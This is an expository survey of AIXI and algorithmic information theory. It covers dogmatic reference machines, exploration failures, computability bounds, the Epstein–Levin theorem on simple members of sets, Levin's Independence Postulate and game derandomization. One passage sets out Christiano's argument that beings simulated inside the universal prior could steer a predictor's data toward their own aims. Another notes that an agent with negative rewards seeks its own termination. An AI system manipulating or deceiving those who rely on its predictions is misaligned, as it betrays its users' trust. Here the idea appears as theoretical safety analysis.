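Changing the reference machine causes a predictor to make only a limited number of extra errors. Leike and Hutter (2015) prove in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that AIXI has no such limit. For any computable policy π, even "always do nothing", they build a reference machine on which AIXI follows π as long as the expected future reward from π stays above a tiny threshold.

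The construction starts with an environment ν that gives every reply with the same probability as the ordinary mixture ξ as long as the agent follows π. After the first action that departs from π, ν gives reward 0 forever. A program can approximate these probabilities from below, so ν is one of the environments in the mixture.

The new machine looks at how a program begins. If the first bit is 1, it runs ν. If the program begins with seven zeros, it runs the rest on the old machine. Any other program produces nothing. The new machine is still universal, because it can run every old program at a cost of seven extra bits. Its mixture is

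ξ′ = 1/2 · ν + 1/128 · ξ

At the start, ν has 64 times the weight of ξ. While the agent follows π, both assign the same probability to each reply, so no observation can change this ratio. Leike and Hutter call ξ′ a dogmatic prior.

On a scale where 1 means the highest possible reward in every remaining round, departing from π is worth at most 1/65, or about 0.0154, because AIXI then gets nothing with probability 64/65 and at best 1 with probability 1/65. Following π is worth whatever the ordinary mixture expects π to earn. If this is more than 1/64, or about 0.0156, following π is the only optimal action. Each further zero in front of the old programs halves this threshold.

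The same seven bits can keep AIXI from ever exploring, but they would hardly affect a predictor. They raise Solomonoff's bound on the predictor's total squared error by 7 · ln 2 / 2, or about 2.4.

Leike and Hutter apply this to a prediction task that gives a reward of 1 for every correct bit. If π gets exactly every third bit right, so does AIXI with the dogmatic prior for π, while random guessing gets half of them right. In a bandit problem, AIXI with a dogmatic prior can stay forever with a slot machine that pays very little. An AIXI that counts only the next reward escapes from the prediction trap. Once it is almost certain that π's next guess is wrong, it expects almost no reward from following π. It then guesses differently and earns a reward, which proves that the environment isn't ν.

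A second construction, the indifference prior, works for a fixed lifetime of m rounds with two possible actions. The new machine reads the first m bits of each program as a list of switches, one for each round. Where a switch is 1, the machine swaps the agent's action for the other one before passing it to the rest of the program. The mixture gives every list of switches equal weight, so whatever the agent does, the rest of the program receives every list of m actions with equal weight. The expected reward therefore doesn't depend on the agent's actions, so every policy is optimal.

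This machine is easier to reject than the dogmatic one because it has no programs of m bits or fewer and the construction works only for that lifetime. Solomonoff induction has a similar weakness. If the shortest program for a sequence has more than m bits, the error bound allows an error at each of the first m steps.

### Every policy is Pareto optimal

AIXI is Pareto optimal for every reference machine. Leike and Hutter show that every other policy is too, so Pareto optimality cannot distinguish a good agent from a bad one.

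Suppose some policy were at least as good as "do nothing" in every environment, and better in one. The two policies must differ somewhere, so there is a history after which the first policy acts and "do nothing" does not. We can build an environment that reproduces this history and then checks the next action. The environment gives reward 1 forever if the agent does nothing, and reward 0 forever otherwise. "Do nothing" gets more reward in this environment, which contradicts the assumption.

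The argument works for any policy, not just "do nothing", including uncomputable ones, because the program for the environment only has to store one finite history and one action. The environment can be built with finitely many states, so restricting the class to finite-state environments would not help. AIXI has the highest possible Legg–Hutter score, but that score uses the same prior and depends on the reference machine in the same way.

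### When exploration stops

Laurent Orseau had already proved in 2010 and 2013 that AIXI does not become optimal in every computable environment, even in the long run. AIXI can fail this way without a specially built machine, as a simple example shows.

In each round, an agent can stay put and get a reward of 0.5, or push at a door. If the door is locked, the agent gets 0 for that round. If it is unlocked, the agent gets 1 in that round and every later one. In one environment the door stays locked forever. In the others it unlocks in some round T, with a different T in each environment. The agent can find out whether the door is unlocked only by pushing.

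With a discount factor of 0.95, an open door is worth an extra 0.5 per round over about 20 rounds, or 10 in total. A failed push loses 0.5, so pushing is worthwhile only if the probability that the door is open exceeds 1/21.

A failed push in round 100 rules out every T up to 100, which leaves only the environments where the door unlocks later. Their total weight shrinks with each failed push, since the weights have a finite sum. Once their total probability is below 1/21, the agent never pushes again. But if the door unlocks after that, the agent collects 0.5 forever when it could have collected 1. This environment is computable, and its program is short if T is easy to describe.

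The agent has acted correctly by its own prior. Leike and Hutter trace the problem to discounting, which makes an agent use what it knows before it has explored enough. Its early choices depend heavily on the prior, and without further exploration nothing corrects the prior's bias.

### Other exploration rules

One reply is to make the agent explore more than the expectimax formula prescribes. Tor Lattimore's BayesExp, from 2013, adds phases of exploration to a Bayesian agent. The resulting agent is weakly asymptotically optimal: on any reference machine and in every computable environment, the gap between its expected future reward and the best possible one tends to zero when averaged over time. Strong asymptotic optimality requires the gap itself to tend to zero, and Lattimore and Hutter proved in 2011 that this is impossible for the class of all computable environments.

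Thompson sampling explores by drawing one environment at random, according to the agent's current probabilities, and following the best policy for that environment for a while before drawing again. In the door example, once the door could be open, the chance of drawing an environment where it is already open stays above a fixed positive number, because staying put produces no evidence against such environments. The agent will therefore push eventually. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (2016) proves the result in its title, with convergence on average over the agent's random draws.

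Leike's thesis *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) connects this to regret, the total reward an agent loses compared with the best policy. If the environment always lets the agent recover from its mistakes, the regret of Thompson sampling grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so the average loss per round tends to zero.

These guarantees are weaker than they sound because asymptotic optimality compares the agent only with the best policy from its current position onwards. An agent in hell, where no policy can earn any reward, therefore counts as optimal. Leike and Hutter also object that BayesExp has to try actions it already considers very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. An agent may never discover a better option if it explores too little, but exploring may lead it into a trap. Leike and Hutter leave open which criterion a generally intelligent agent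 should meet.

### The search for a natural machine

Another reply is that nobody would choose a dogmatic machine, and that AIXI should use a natural one. In 2010, Markus Müller tried to define natural machines objectively. He considered a random walk among universal machines, in which moving from one machine to another is more likely if the first needs only a short program to simulate the second. A stable long-run distribution over the machines could have supplied their weights, but he proved that this walk has none.

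Hutter had suggested accepting a machine only if a familiar reference machine can simulate it with a short program. One could also require the reverse. Both requirements depend on the familiar machine, and neither excludes dogmatic priors. In the example above, the dogmatic machine simulates the old one with seven extra bits. The old machine simulates the dogmatic one with a program whose length Leike and Hutter bound by the complexity of π and of the threshold, plus a constant for the machine. For a policy as simple as "do nothing", both programs are short.

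This leaves people to judge which machines are reasonable. They can reject a machine that devotes half of its programs to punishing one kind of behaviour, because it is obviously contrived. But no theorem shows that an ordinary programming language is free of milder biases, or that AIXI would overcome them.

### Agents inside the prior

Paul Christiano argued in a 2016 essay, *What Does the Universal Prior Actually Look Like?*, that the prior may be dangerous even on an ordinary machine. Some short programs simulate a whole universe with simple laws, and intelligent beings might evolve in it. If these beings worked out that someone elsewhere bases decisions on the universal prior, they could control the part of their universe that the program outputs, making it match that person's data and then depart from it when that served their aims. The intended program has to describe our physics and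 also pick out one stream of data from everything in our world. The beings can choose which data to imitate, so Christiano suspects that a program containing them could be shorter. Shorter programs get more weight, by a factor of about a thousand for every 10 bits. One reply is that specifying such a universe and the place where its output appears also takes many bits, and that the beings must divide their influence among many possible targets. Nobody has calculated either program's length. Another reply is that dominance limits the damage, since each wrong prediction reduces the weight of the program that made it. This protects a predictor in the long run, but a single wrong prediction may do lasting damage if it leads an agent to take an irreversible action. A third reply is that any practical approximation would have limited computing time and could not run programs that simulate civilisations.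 This is plausible, but the ideal prior would still have the problem.

### What happens to the missing probability

Like M, the mixture ξ is a semimeasure, because some programs stop producing replies. An agent needs a rule for valuing a future in which the replies stop.

*On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015), a peer-reviewed conference paper, shows that the original definition for endless lives mishandles environments that can end. That definition calculates the expected total reward over the histories that reach round m, and then lets m grow. It therefore ignores any rewards the agent received in histories that ended earlier. Suppose one action gives a reward of 1 and ends the environment, while another gives 0.01 followed by zeros forever. The original definition assigns the first action a value of 0 and the second a value of 0.01, so the agent takes the second. The recursive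 definition counts each reward in the round when it arrives, so the agent correctly takes the first.

Under the recursive definition, an environment that stops producing output has the same value as one that gives a reward of 0 forever. In 2016, Jarryd Martin, Tom Everitt and Hutter interpreted the missing probability as the agent's chance of death. Death is as bad as the worst possible future if rewards lie between 0 and 1, but as good as the best if they lie between −1 and 0, in which case the agent tries to die. In an environment that is certain to continue, subtracting 1 from every reward would not change any decision.

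Wyeth and Hutter question whether the missing probability should be interpreted as a chance of death, since they know of no strong argument that it tends to match the actual chance of dying. A program that computes forever without printing anything has stopped making predictions, but the world need not end. They propose treating the missing probability as ignorance. The semimeasure then represents the set of all probability distributions that give every event at least as much probability as the semimeasure does. Each distribution spreads the missing probability differently over the possible continuations. The value of a policy is its lowest expected reward under any distribution in this set. For a semimeasure of this kind, this value equals the Choquet integral, a way of averaging that still works when probabilities do not add up.

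If 0 is a possible reward and no reward is negative, the worst continuation gives a reward of 0 forever, so this value equals the recursive one. Otherwise they can differ, and Wyeth and Hutter give an example in which the difference matters. An agent chooses between action 1, which gives a reward of 1, and action 2, which gives a reward of 2 but stops the environment with probability 1/2 before the reward arrives. The discount factors are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, …. Always choosing action 1 has value 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1. With action 2, the chance of still receiving rewards also halves each round, so the value is 2 · (1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + …) = 2/3. Action 1 is therefore better if stopping means death.

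If we interpret the end of the predictions as ignorance about what comes next, even the worst continuation gives a reward of 1 per round, because 1 is the smallest reward in the example. The rounds after the predictions stop then add another 2/3 on average, which raises the value of always choosing action 2 to 4/3 and makes action 2 better.

Wyeth and Hutter also let the agent maximise any continuous utility function on histories, not only a sum of rewards. Continuity means that events far enough in the future make almost no difference to the utility. They describe their analysis as exploratory. They note that treating the missing probability as ignorance doesn't by itself justify assuming the worst, and that a well-founded way to normalise the semimeasure might be better.

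### How far AIXI is from computable

AIXI is not computable on any reference machine. Leike and Hutter prove this by contradiction. If a program could compute AIXI's actions, another program could use it to run an environment that gives reward 0 as long as the agent does what AIXI would do, and reward 1 in every round from the first departure on. AIXI gets no reward in this environment, and because it learns to predict the results of its own policy, the future reward it expects tends to zero. But the environment is deterministic and consistent with every reply so far, so its probability never falls below its initial weight w. The expected reward for departing is therefore always at least w. Once AIXI expects less than w from its own policy, it must depart, which contradicts the assumption that it keeps following that policy.

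Two things make it difficult for a computer to approximate AIXI, even in the limit. First, two actions may have exactly the same value, which is hard to establish because approximations can agree to a thousand decimal places and still differ later. An agent can avoid this problem by accepting any action whose value is within a small margin ε of the best. Second, the original definition for endless lives counts only histories that continue forever, and no finite computation can confirm that a history does. The recursive definition removes this difficulty.

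The table gives the lowest level of the arithmetical hierarchy at which Leike and Hutter place each version. Δ⁰₂ is another name for the limit computable functions, and a larger subscript means a higher level.

| Version of AIXI | Exactly optimal | Within ε of optimal |
|---|---|---|
| Original value, endless life with discounting | Δ⁰₄ | Δ⁰₃ |
| Original value, fixed lifetime | Δ⁰₃ | Δ⁰₂ |
| Recursive value, either kind of life | Δ⁰₃ | Δ⁰₂ |

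The table gives upper bounds, so some versions might be easier to compute than listed. But for the original value with an endless life, Leike and Hutter construct a reference machine on which even the near-optimal version is not limit computable.

The recursive version with a margin is limit computable on every reference machine. A program approximates the value of each action and outputs the one that currently looks best, and its output eventually settles on an action whose value is within the margin of the best. On some machines, the final outputs could be used to solve the halting problem, so in general no program can produce answers that are known to be final.

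Wyeth and Hutter show that their pessimistic value before the first action is lower-computable if no utility is negative and a program can approximate the utility function from below. Under the death interpretation, the value is generally not lower-computable when rewards can be negative. But choosing a near-optimal action requires only limit computable values, so this improvement does not bring AIXI any closer to being computable.

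Most of the difficulty comes from not knowing the environment. If the environment is known, computable and certain to continue, and the discount factors are also computable, an ordinary program can find an action within a given margin of optimal. It only has to look ahead until the remaining discounted rewards total less than half that margin.

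## Why a probable set contains a simple member

Observations usually leave a set D of several hypotheses that fit the data. By Occam's razor, we would choose the simplest member of D, and no other member has more weight under the universal prior. But Levin (2014) points out in *Occam Bound on Lowest Complexity of Elements* that the complicated members may together outweigh the simple ones. Suppose the simplest hypothesis in D has 100 bits and D also contains 2⁶⁰ hypotheses of 120 bits each. The simplest has a weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰, and the others have a combined weight of 2⁻⁶⁰, about a trillion times as much, so under this prior the simplest hypothesis is almost certainly wrong.

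The Epstein–Levin theorem rules this out for all but very unusual sets. Let m(D) be the sum of m(x) over all members of a finite set D, which is the probability that the reference machine prints some member of D and stops when its input comes from coin tosses. Then the simplest member x satisfies

K(x) ≤ −log m(D) + I(D;H)

up to a logarithmic term, where I(D;H) is the halting information of D. In the example, −log m(D) is 60. If D had almost no halting information, it would have to contain a hypothesis of about 60 bits, and it does not, so its halting information must be about 40 bits or more. The reverse inequality is easy. The simplest member alone contributes 2^−K(x) to m(D), so K(x) can't be smaller than −log m(D), up to a constant.

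The theorem first appeared in a 2011 preprint, Epstein and Levin's *Sets Have Simple Members*. Levin, who credits Epstein with the central idea, published a version less than four pages long in a peer-reviewed journal in 2016. Later results use the theorem to find short winning agents and short rules that complete partial data.

The coding theorem for single objects doesn't extend directly to sets. Sets can overlap, so their probabilities can sum to far more than one, and the theorem's decoder would run out of codewords.

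The theorem resolves Levin's worry only up to a logarithmic term, which can matter. If −log m(D) is 80 and the logarithmic term is 2 log 80, or about 12.6 bits, the simplest member may have only 1/6,400 of the combined probability. Complicated hypotheses can then outweigh it, though by a factor of thousands instead of a trillion.

### Halting information

The halting information of x is K(x) − K(x | H), the number of bits by which knowing the halting sequence H shortens the shortest description of x. For a finite set, x is a list of the members. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has close to no halting information, because knowing which programs halt doesn't help to describe the tosses.

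Objects with high halting information are called exotic. Chaitin's number Ω, the probability that the reference machine halts when coin tosses supply its program, has as much halting information as possible. Without H, its first million binary digits have a complexity of about a million bits, as coin tosses would. Given H, a short program can compute these digits from the number one million, a number that takes about 40 bits to encode. Their halting information is therefore close to a million bits.

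### Two sets of random strings

Let D consist of 2²⁰ strings, about a million, each the result of 100 coin tosses. Almost all of them have a complexity of about 100 bits, ignoring the cost of specifying the length. Their total probability is about 2²⁰ · 2⁻¹⁰⁰ = 2⁻⁸⁰. Coin tosses produce almost no halting information, so the theorem predicts that D has a member with a complexity of about 80 bits.

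We can check this by counting. A string that ends in 17 zeros has a program of about 83 bits, which stores the first 83 bits and appends the zeros. Each member of D has one chance in 2¹⁷ of ending this way, so D contains eight such strings on average, and the chance that it contains none is about e⁻⁸, or 1 in 3,000. D is unlikely to contain a much simpler string. There are fewer than 2⁷⁰ programs shorter than 70 bits, so the chance that any of them prints a member of D is below 2²⁰ · 2⁷⁰ / 2¹⁰⁰, or 1 in 1,024.

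A simple averaging argument gives a weaker bound without the Epstein–Levin theorem. If D has |D| members, the most probable one has at least 1/|D| of the total probability m(D), so its complexity is at most −log m(D) + log |D|. In this example, the bound is 80 + 20 = 100 bits. The theorem removes the log |D| term for sets with little halting information. This improvement is at most log |D|, so it matters most when D is very large, as sets of hypotheses usually are.

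The second set, D, contains all incompressible strings of n bits. *On the Algorithmic Probability of Sets* (Epstein, 2019) works out this example in full. Here n is a million, and a string is incompressible if its shortest program has at least n − 1 bits. More than half of all n-bit strings qualify. A program that specifies n and then copies n coin tosses therefore prints a member of D more than half the time, so −log m(D) is at most about 40, the number of bits needed to specify n. But every member of D has a complexity of at least 999,999 bits. By the theorem, D's halting information must be about a million bits.

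A direct calculation gives the same result. The first member of the list D is incompressible and can be read off from D, so K(D) is at least about a million. Given H and n, a short program can compute the complexity of every n-bit string and list the incompressible ones, so K(D | H) is only about 40.

A set can be just as large without being exotic. *On the Conditional Complexity of Sets of Strings* (Epstein, 2021) considers the set of all strings that begin with a given string x and continue with any m bits. If x records 1,000 coin tosses and m is also 1,000, most members have a complexity of about 2,000 bits, but x followed by 1,000 zeros has a complexity of only about 1,000 bits. The string x has almost no halting information, and the set has about as much as x.

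In a second form of the theorem, the information D carries about its members replaces −log m(D). In the first example, a 20-bit index picks out a member once D is known, so D carries about 80 of the 100 bits of each member. The set of all incompressible strings carries almost no information about most of its members, but a great deal about H. Levin also describes intermediate sets that carry i bits of information about most of their members and h bits about H. Their members have complexity i + h. By the theorem, the simplest member of any set has complexity at most this sum, up to a logarithmic term.

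Epstein uses this form to study lossy compression. Suppose a rough copy of a photograph shares 1,000 bits of information with the original and also contains 5,000 bits of random speckle. If the photograph isn't exotic, another copy within the same error limit has a complexity of about 1,000 bits.

### A short list that meets almost every probable set

In the first example, the list of strings ending in 17 zeros did not have to be adapted to D. The proof of the theorem constructs such a list for other kinds of sets.

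We first need a simple probability distribution P over finite sets of which D is a typical member. A code built from P can describe D in about −log P(D) bits. The randomness deficiency of D is the number of bits that the shortest program for D, given P, saves over this code. D is typical if its deficiency is small. The set of 2²⁰ random strings is typical of the uniform distribution over all sets of that size. If all its members ended in 0, its deficiency would be about a million bits, one for each string. It could still be typical of the uniform distribution over sets whose members all end in 0, which is also simple. Kolmogorov called an object stochastic if it is typical of some simple distribution.

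Suppose we draw a list of 10 · 2⁸⁰ strings independently from m. If a set has probability at least 2⁻⁸⁰ under m, the chance that the list contains none of its members is at most e⁻¹⁰, or about 1 in 22,000. This holds for every such set, so if we weight the sets by P, the expected share that the list misses is also at most e⁻¹⁰. At least one list must therefore miss no more than this share. A program that knows P can search through all lists in order and take the first such list.

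Every string on this list is fairly simple, because a program can print it from P, a few parameters and the string's 84-bit position on the list. So if D contains a string on the list, that string has a complexity of about 84 bits plus the complexity of P.

If D contains no item on the list, it belongs to a group of sets with a total probability of at most 1/22,000. A code for this group alone shortens the description of each of its sets by about 14 bits, so D has a deficiency of about 14 bits, minus the bits needed to describe the group. Making the list ten times longer adds little more than 3 bits to the description of an item's position but increases the saving to about 144 bits. The list can therefore be made long enough to include a member of D whatever D's deficiency, and the number of extra bits grows only with the logarithm of the deficiency.

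This search uses m, which no program can compute. Epstein stops the approximation of m at a point where D already has enough probability, and gives the search program a string b that specifies this point. The string is close to a prefix of Ω, so it is easy to compute from H, and a program can also find it from D and a few small numbers. Its bits are therefore part of the information that D shares with H, and are already included in the term I(D;H).

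### Why a set that escapes the list is exotic

The last step is to show that a set with little halting information is always typical of some simple distribution. Epstein proves this by rearranging the reference machine's programs along a line from 0 to 1. Each string of bits stands for the segment of numbers whose binary digits begin with it, so 10 stands for the segment from 0.5 to 0.75. We run all programs in parallel, and each time a program of length l halts, we give its output the next free stretch of width 2⁻ˡ, starting from the left. The stretches fill the line from 0 to Ω, and no program to the right of Ω halts. The new programs for an output are the strings whose segments just fit into its stretch, and they are at most two bits longer than the old ones.

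Suppose we read the shortest program for D one bit at a time. At first, the bits read so far stand for a segment that contains Ω, so some continuations halt and others don't. Eventually the segment lies entirely to the left of Ω, and from then on every continuation halts if it is long enough. Let v be the bits read when this first happens. For example, if Ω begins 0.1011 in binary and the program begins 1001, then the segments for 1 and 10 contain Ω, but the segment for 100 ends at 0.625, before Ω. So v is 100, and all but its last bit match the first two binary digits of Ω.

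If we start the machine with v and toss coins for the remaining bits, it always halts, so a program given v can compute the probability of every output. D is typical of this distribution up to a logarithmic term. If it were not, D would have a much shorter description given v, which would lead to a program for D shorter than its shortest program, which is impossible.

If v is short, the distribution is simple. If v is long, most of it is a beginning of Ω, and a program with access to H can compute v from its length alone. Access to H therefore shortens the description of D by almost the length of v. If v has 1,000 bits, for example, D has about 1,000 bits of halting information. The complexity of the distribution is thus at most about I(D;H), and this is the term that the list argument added to the length of the winning program for a member.

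### The proof as a game

Muchnik, Shen and Vyugin (2012), in *Game arguments in computability theory and algorithmic information theory*, prove the part about typical sets without using a stopped approximation of m, by turning the problem into a game between Alice and Bob. Alice gives weights to strings and can increase them at any time, but the total may never exceed 1. Bob can permanently mark up to a fixed number of strings. He can also permanently mark sets, as long as the marked sets' total probability under P stays below a small limit δ. Bob wins if every set whose weight ends up above 2⁻ᵏ is either marked or contains a marked string.

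Bob can play well by marking strings at random. When Alice adds a weight ε to a string, he marks it with probability c · 2ᵏ · ε, or with certainty if this exceeds 1. If a set reaches weight 2⁻ᵏ and none of its strings is marked, he marks the set. The chance that he has to mark a given set is at most e⁻ᶜ, however Alice divides her weight into steps. On average he marks at most c · 2ᵏ strings, because Alice has a total weight of only 1. If c is slightly larger than the natural logarithm of 1/δ, he has a positive chance of staying within both limits.

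Alice therefore has no strategy that beats Bob every time. Once the weights are rounded, the game is finite and both players see every move, so one of them must have a strategy that always wins. That player must be Bob. His strategy needs no coin tosses, and a program can find it by search.

To prove the theorem, let Alice's weights be the rising approximations to m. The strings that Bob marks are simple because there are few of them and a program can list them. Any set he marks has a high deficiency, so D, being typical, stays unmarked and must contain a marked string. If P has complexity at most α and D has a deficiency of at most β, the simplest member of D has complexity at most

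k + K(k) + log K(k) + α + O(log β)

up to a constant. O(log β) stands for a fixed multiple of log β. This proof shows where each part of the slack comes from, but it covers only stochastic sets. The link between the other sets and the halting sequence still needs the argument about Ω.

### Why computation cannot produce halting information

A random process has little chance of producing an exotic object from scratch. Suppose a program uses coin tosses to produce x with probability P(x). Up to a constant factor, 2^I(x;H) is m(x | H)/m(x), where m(x | H) is the universal prior on a machine that can consult H. By dominance, m(x) is at least 2^−K(P) · P(x). If we average the ratio over P, we get

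Σ P(x) · m(x | H)/m(x) ≤ 2^K(P) · Σ m(x | H) ≤ 2^K(P)

and so the chance that x has more than K(P) + k bits of halting information is at most 2⁻ᵏ, up to a constant factor. For a program of 100 bits, the chance of getting more than 120 bits is about one in a million.

Most processes start from existing data, though, which is a harder case. In *Randomness Conservation Inequalities; Information and Independence in Mathematical Theories* (2026, a reissue of his 1984 journal article), Levin proves that processing x cannot increase its information about another string y by more than a constant that depends on the process. He compares such processing to interrogating a witness who knows nothing about the crime. If the processing includes coin tosses, the information may increase by k bits, but only with probability about 2⁻ᵏ.

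These conservation inequalities depend on the exact definition of information. Levin uses K(x) + K(y) − K(x, y), the number of bits saved by describing two strings together. For finite strings, K(x) − K(x | y) differs from this by at most a logarithmic term, but it violates the inequalities even when the processing only cuts x in half.

The constant matters too, because an algorithm can pass on halting information built into it. It can add only about as many bits of this information as its own length. For example, a program that contains a million digits of Ω can print them, but such a program is already exotic.

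### The Independence Postulate

Unlike the theorem and the conservation inequalities, which are mathematics, the claim that exotic objects do not occur in nature is a thesis about the physical world. Levin's *Forbidden Information* calls it the Independence Postulate. Suppose an n-bit mathematical statement defines a sequence X, and k bits of instructions are enough to locate a sequence Y in the physical world. According to the postulate, X and Y share fewer than k + n + c bits of information, where c is a small constant.

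H has a short mathematical definition, so a file that we can locate with 200 bits has at most about 200 bits of halting information, plus a constant, however large the file is. If a short computation produces a set D of hypotheses from such a file, the simplest member of D has complexity at most about −log m(D) + 200.

The postulate resembles the Church–Turing thesis, which holds that a Turing machine can compute every function that a physical process can compute. Levin argues that his postulate is stronger and more useful. The Church–Turing thesis excludes no finite string, because a program can quote any of them. The postulate applies to finite strings, and it excludes objects that contain only part of the forbidden information. It also allows coin tosses, which no short program can reproduce but which no short mathematical statement defines either.

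Kurt Gödel proved that no algorithm can list a consistent set of axioms that settles every question of arithmetic, but he thought mathematicians might keep recognising new axioms by insight. Levin proves that any consistent way of answering all questions of up to n bits contains nearly n bits of information about a particular sequence closely related to Ω. He concludes that, if the postulate is true, neither insight nor any other physical process can supply these answers for large n. *Outliers, Dynamics, and the Independence Postulate* (2022) applies the same reasoning to an entire mathematical library, which would share almost no information with the list of all arithmetical truths.

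Levin's argument for the postulate is inductive. Science explains complicated processes by simpler ones, using deterministic and random models, and neither kind of model can increase information about a mathematical target. A source of halting information would therefore have to be an elementary process with no further explanation. He concedes that nobody can rule this out. He compares the postulate to the impossibility of generating power from uniform heat, which also cannot be proved but has strong arguments for it.

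Physics offers some possible exceptions. In *Computable Functions, the Church-Turing Thesis and the Quantum Measurement Problem*, Srikanth argues that quantum mechanics in principle permits measurements that would contradict the Church–Turing thesis if someone could perform them. He suggests that nature may prevent this by limiting how finely quantum states can differ. His argument concerns the mathematical formalism and does not identify a device that produces uncomputable output.

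*Some Implications of the Independence Postulate for Physics* (2023), a preprint, finds a conflict between the postulate and the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which every possible outcome of a measurement occurs in some branch of the universe. If we measure a million particles that each give 0 or 1 with equal probability, the results in one branch are the first million digits of Ω. In a single world, this outcome has a probability of 2^−1,000,000, which is small enough to ignore, but in many worlds the branch exists. One reply is that locating this branch takes about a million bits of instructions, and the postulate allows an object with an address that long to have a million bits of halting information. The preprint also raises a problem for constructor theory, which describes physics by dividing transformations into possible and impossible ones, because it is unclear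 whether producing a long beginning of H would count as possible.

The postulate is also hard to test. Suppose someone claimed that a device prints H. If the device wrongly reported that a program never halts, we could discover the error by running the program until it halted. But no finite test could confirm all its correct reports that programs never halt. A program also can't compute the halting information of a given set, so in practice we have to argue that a set is not exotic from how it arose.

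## Turning a lucky random agent into a short deterministic one

The Epstein–Levin theorem applies to sets of any finite objects, including records of games. *An Information Theoretic Representation of Agent Dynamics as Set Intersections* (Epstein and Betke, 2011; peer-reviewed conference paper) represents a player by the set of all games the player could take part in. The set has one game for each possible sequence of moves by the opponent, with the player's own moves filled in.

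In two rounds of rock-paper-scissors, a player who always plays rock corresponds to nine games, one for each pair of moves the opponent might make. A player who opens with paper and then copies the opponent's first move also corresponds to nine. The two sets share exactly one game, rock against paper followed by rock against rock, which is the game these two players will play.

Epstein and Betke represent winning by keeping only the games in which the environment gives the required reward. For a chess player called Magnus, these are the games of at most m moves that he loses. Another player can beat Magnus if that player's set of games includes at least one of these.

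Suppose 2ᵏ young players, each of complexity at most r, beat Magnus. Epstein and Betke prove that some player of complexity about r − k beats him too. Their proof treats each young player as the set of all opponents that player can beat, so Magnus is a point in 2ᵏ of these sets. Nikolai Vereshchagin and Paul Vitányi had already shown that such a point also lies in a set of complexity about r − k.

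Vereshchagin and Vitányi's theorem requires a finite pool of possible opponents, and its margin of error grows with the size of the pool. Epstein and Betke built the pool using Levin complexity, which adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length. Their margin of error therefore includes the logarithm of Magnus's Levin complexity, multiplied by an unspecified constant. In a game of 1,000 rounds with two possible moves, a fast program that lists Magnus's games takes somewhat more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps. This adds about 1,000 to his Levin complexity, so its logarithm is only about 10. But if working out his replies takes 2^(2⁵⁰⁰) steps, with no shortcut, the logarithm is about 500, which could easily exceed r − k.

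Epstein later replaced the dependence on running time with a dependence on the environment's halting information. This is never larger than the environment's complexity, up to a constant, so it stays small for an opponent with a short program, even if the opponent's moves take a very long time to compute.

### The theorem

In *Game Derandomization*, Epstein proves a theorem about games in which an agent p and an environment q exchange whole numbers and p wins if q ever halts. Many familiar games fit this form. For example, a chess environment can halt when the agent checkmates it and reply with zeros forever if the game ends any other way.

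Suppose a random agent p beats a deterministic environment q with probability at least w. Then there is a deterministic agent that beats q every time and has a complexity of at most

K(p) − log w + I(⟨p, q⟩;H)

up to a logarithmic term. Here ⟨p, q⟩ is the pair of programs for the agent and the environment. If p is simple, q is not exotic and p wins one game in a thousand, a deterministic agent of about 10 bits can win every game. This theorem and Epstein's later bounds in this section come from preprints.

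The complexity of the environment q does not appear in the bound. The obvious ways to build a deterministic winner often require long programs. One is to write a program that contains q, simulates it on one sequence of moves after another until q halts, and then plays the sequence it found. This works against any computable deterministic environment that some agent can beat, but it takes K(q) bits plus a constant. Another is to record the moves from one of p's winning games and replay them, which takes about as many bits as the moves contain. The theorem improves on both methods if q is complicated, the game is long and p has a reasonable chance of winning.

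### From a winning set to a winning agent

The proof in *Game Derandomization* has five steps.

1. **Write agents as tables.** We list all possible histories in a fixed order. A deterministic agent is then an infinite table with one action for each history, and a self-delimiting code for the actions turns the table into an infinite sequence of bits. A random agent is a probability distribution over such tables, because we can fill in each entry by drawing an action with the probabilities that p assigns after that history.

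2. **Collect the winning tables.** A win takes finitely many rounds, so it depends on finitely many entries, and the rest of the table can contain anything. A program can therefore go through finite beginnings of tables, play each one against q, and keep those that already contain a complete win. It stops when the beginnings it has kept have a total probability of more than w/2 under p. These form a finite set G.

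3. **Compare p with the universal prior.** By dominance, M gives G a probability of at least 2^−K(p) · w/2, up to a constant factor. So −log M(G) is at most K(p) − log w, up to a constant.

4. **Apply the set theorem.** Epstein uses a version for beginnings of sequences, with M in place of m. It guarantees a program of at most −log M(G) + I(G;H) bits, up to a logarithmic term, that prints a finite sequence beginning with a member of G.

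5. **Read the sequence as an agent.** The sequence lists actions for finitely many histories, including all those that arise in one winning game against q. The agent looks up its action in this list and plays 0 after any other history. Since q is deterministic, the game follows the recorded course and the agent wins.

A short program computes G from p, q and a rounded value of w. This computation adds almost no halting information, so I(G;H) is at most the halting information in the pair (p, q), up to the usual slack. Step 2 stops at w/2 because there may be infinitely many winning games, and stopping there adds only one bit.

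An earlier proof, in *The Outlier Theorem Revisited* (Epstein, 2023), shows more directly why the complexity of q doesn't matter. Suppose a random function F has probability w of giving the required value on every input in a finite list. Then some deterministic function also gives all of these values, with complexity at most K(F) − log w plus the halting information of the list, up to logarithmic terms. An agent is such a function because it maps histories to actions.

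That proof draws a list of candidates from the random function, much as the proof of the set theorem draws a list of strings from m. If p wins with probability 1/512, a list of 5,120 deterministic agents drawn from p almost always contains a winner. Specifying the winner's position on the list takes about 12.3 bits, however complicated the environment is. The rest of the argument is the same as for sets.

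### The labyrinth in numbers

In the labyrinth game, the blindfolded hero names a number in every room and the minotaur decides which corridor the number stands for. Suppose there are 512 rooms with four doors each. Every corridor joins two doors, so there are 1,024 corridors. The game lasts a fixed number of turns, and the hero wins if he is in the room with the ladder on the last turn.

The minotaur can't steer a hero who picks his numbers at random. Even if the minotaur changes the numbering after every move, the hero is equally likely to take any of the four corridors. After a long random walk, he is about equally likely to have just walked through any corridor in the maze, in either direction. That makes 2,048 possibilities, of which 4 end in the goal room, so his chance of being there at the last turn is about 4/2,048, or 1/512.

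By the theorem, a deterministic hero of about 9 bits, not counting the slack and the halting information, finds the ladder. Epstein gives the bound as log(c/d) for c corridors and d doors in the goal room. This is 8 in our example because he includes the factor of 2 in the error term. The number of bits grows slowly with the size of the labyrinth. With 2³⁰ corridors, about a billion, and still four doors in the goal room, it is 29, counting the factor of 2.

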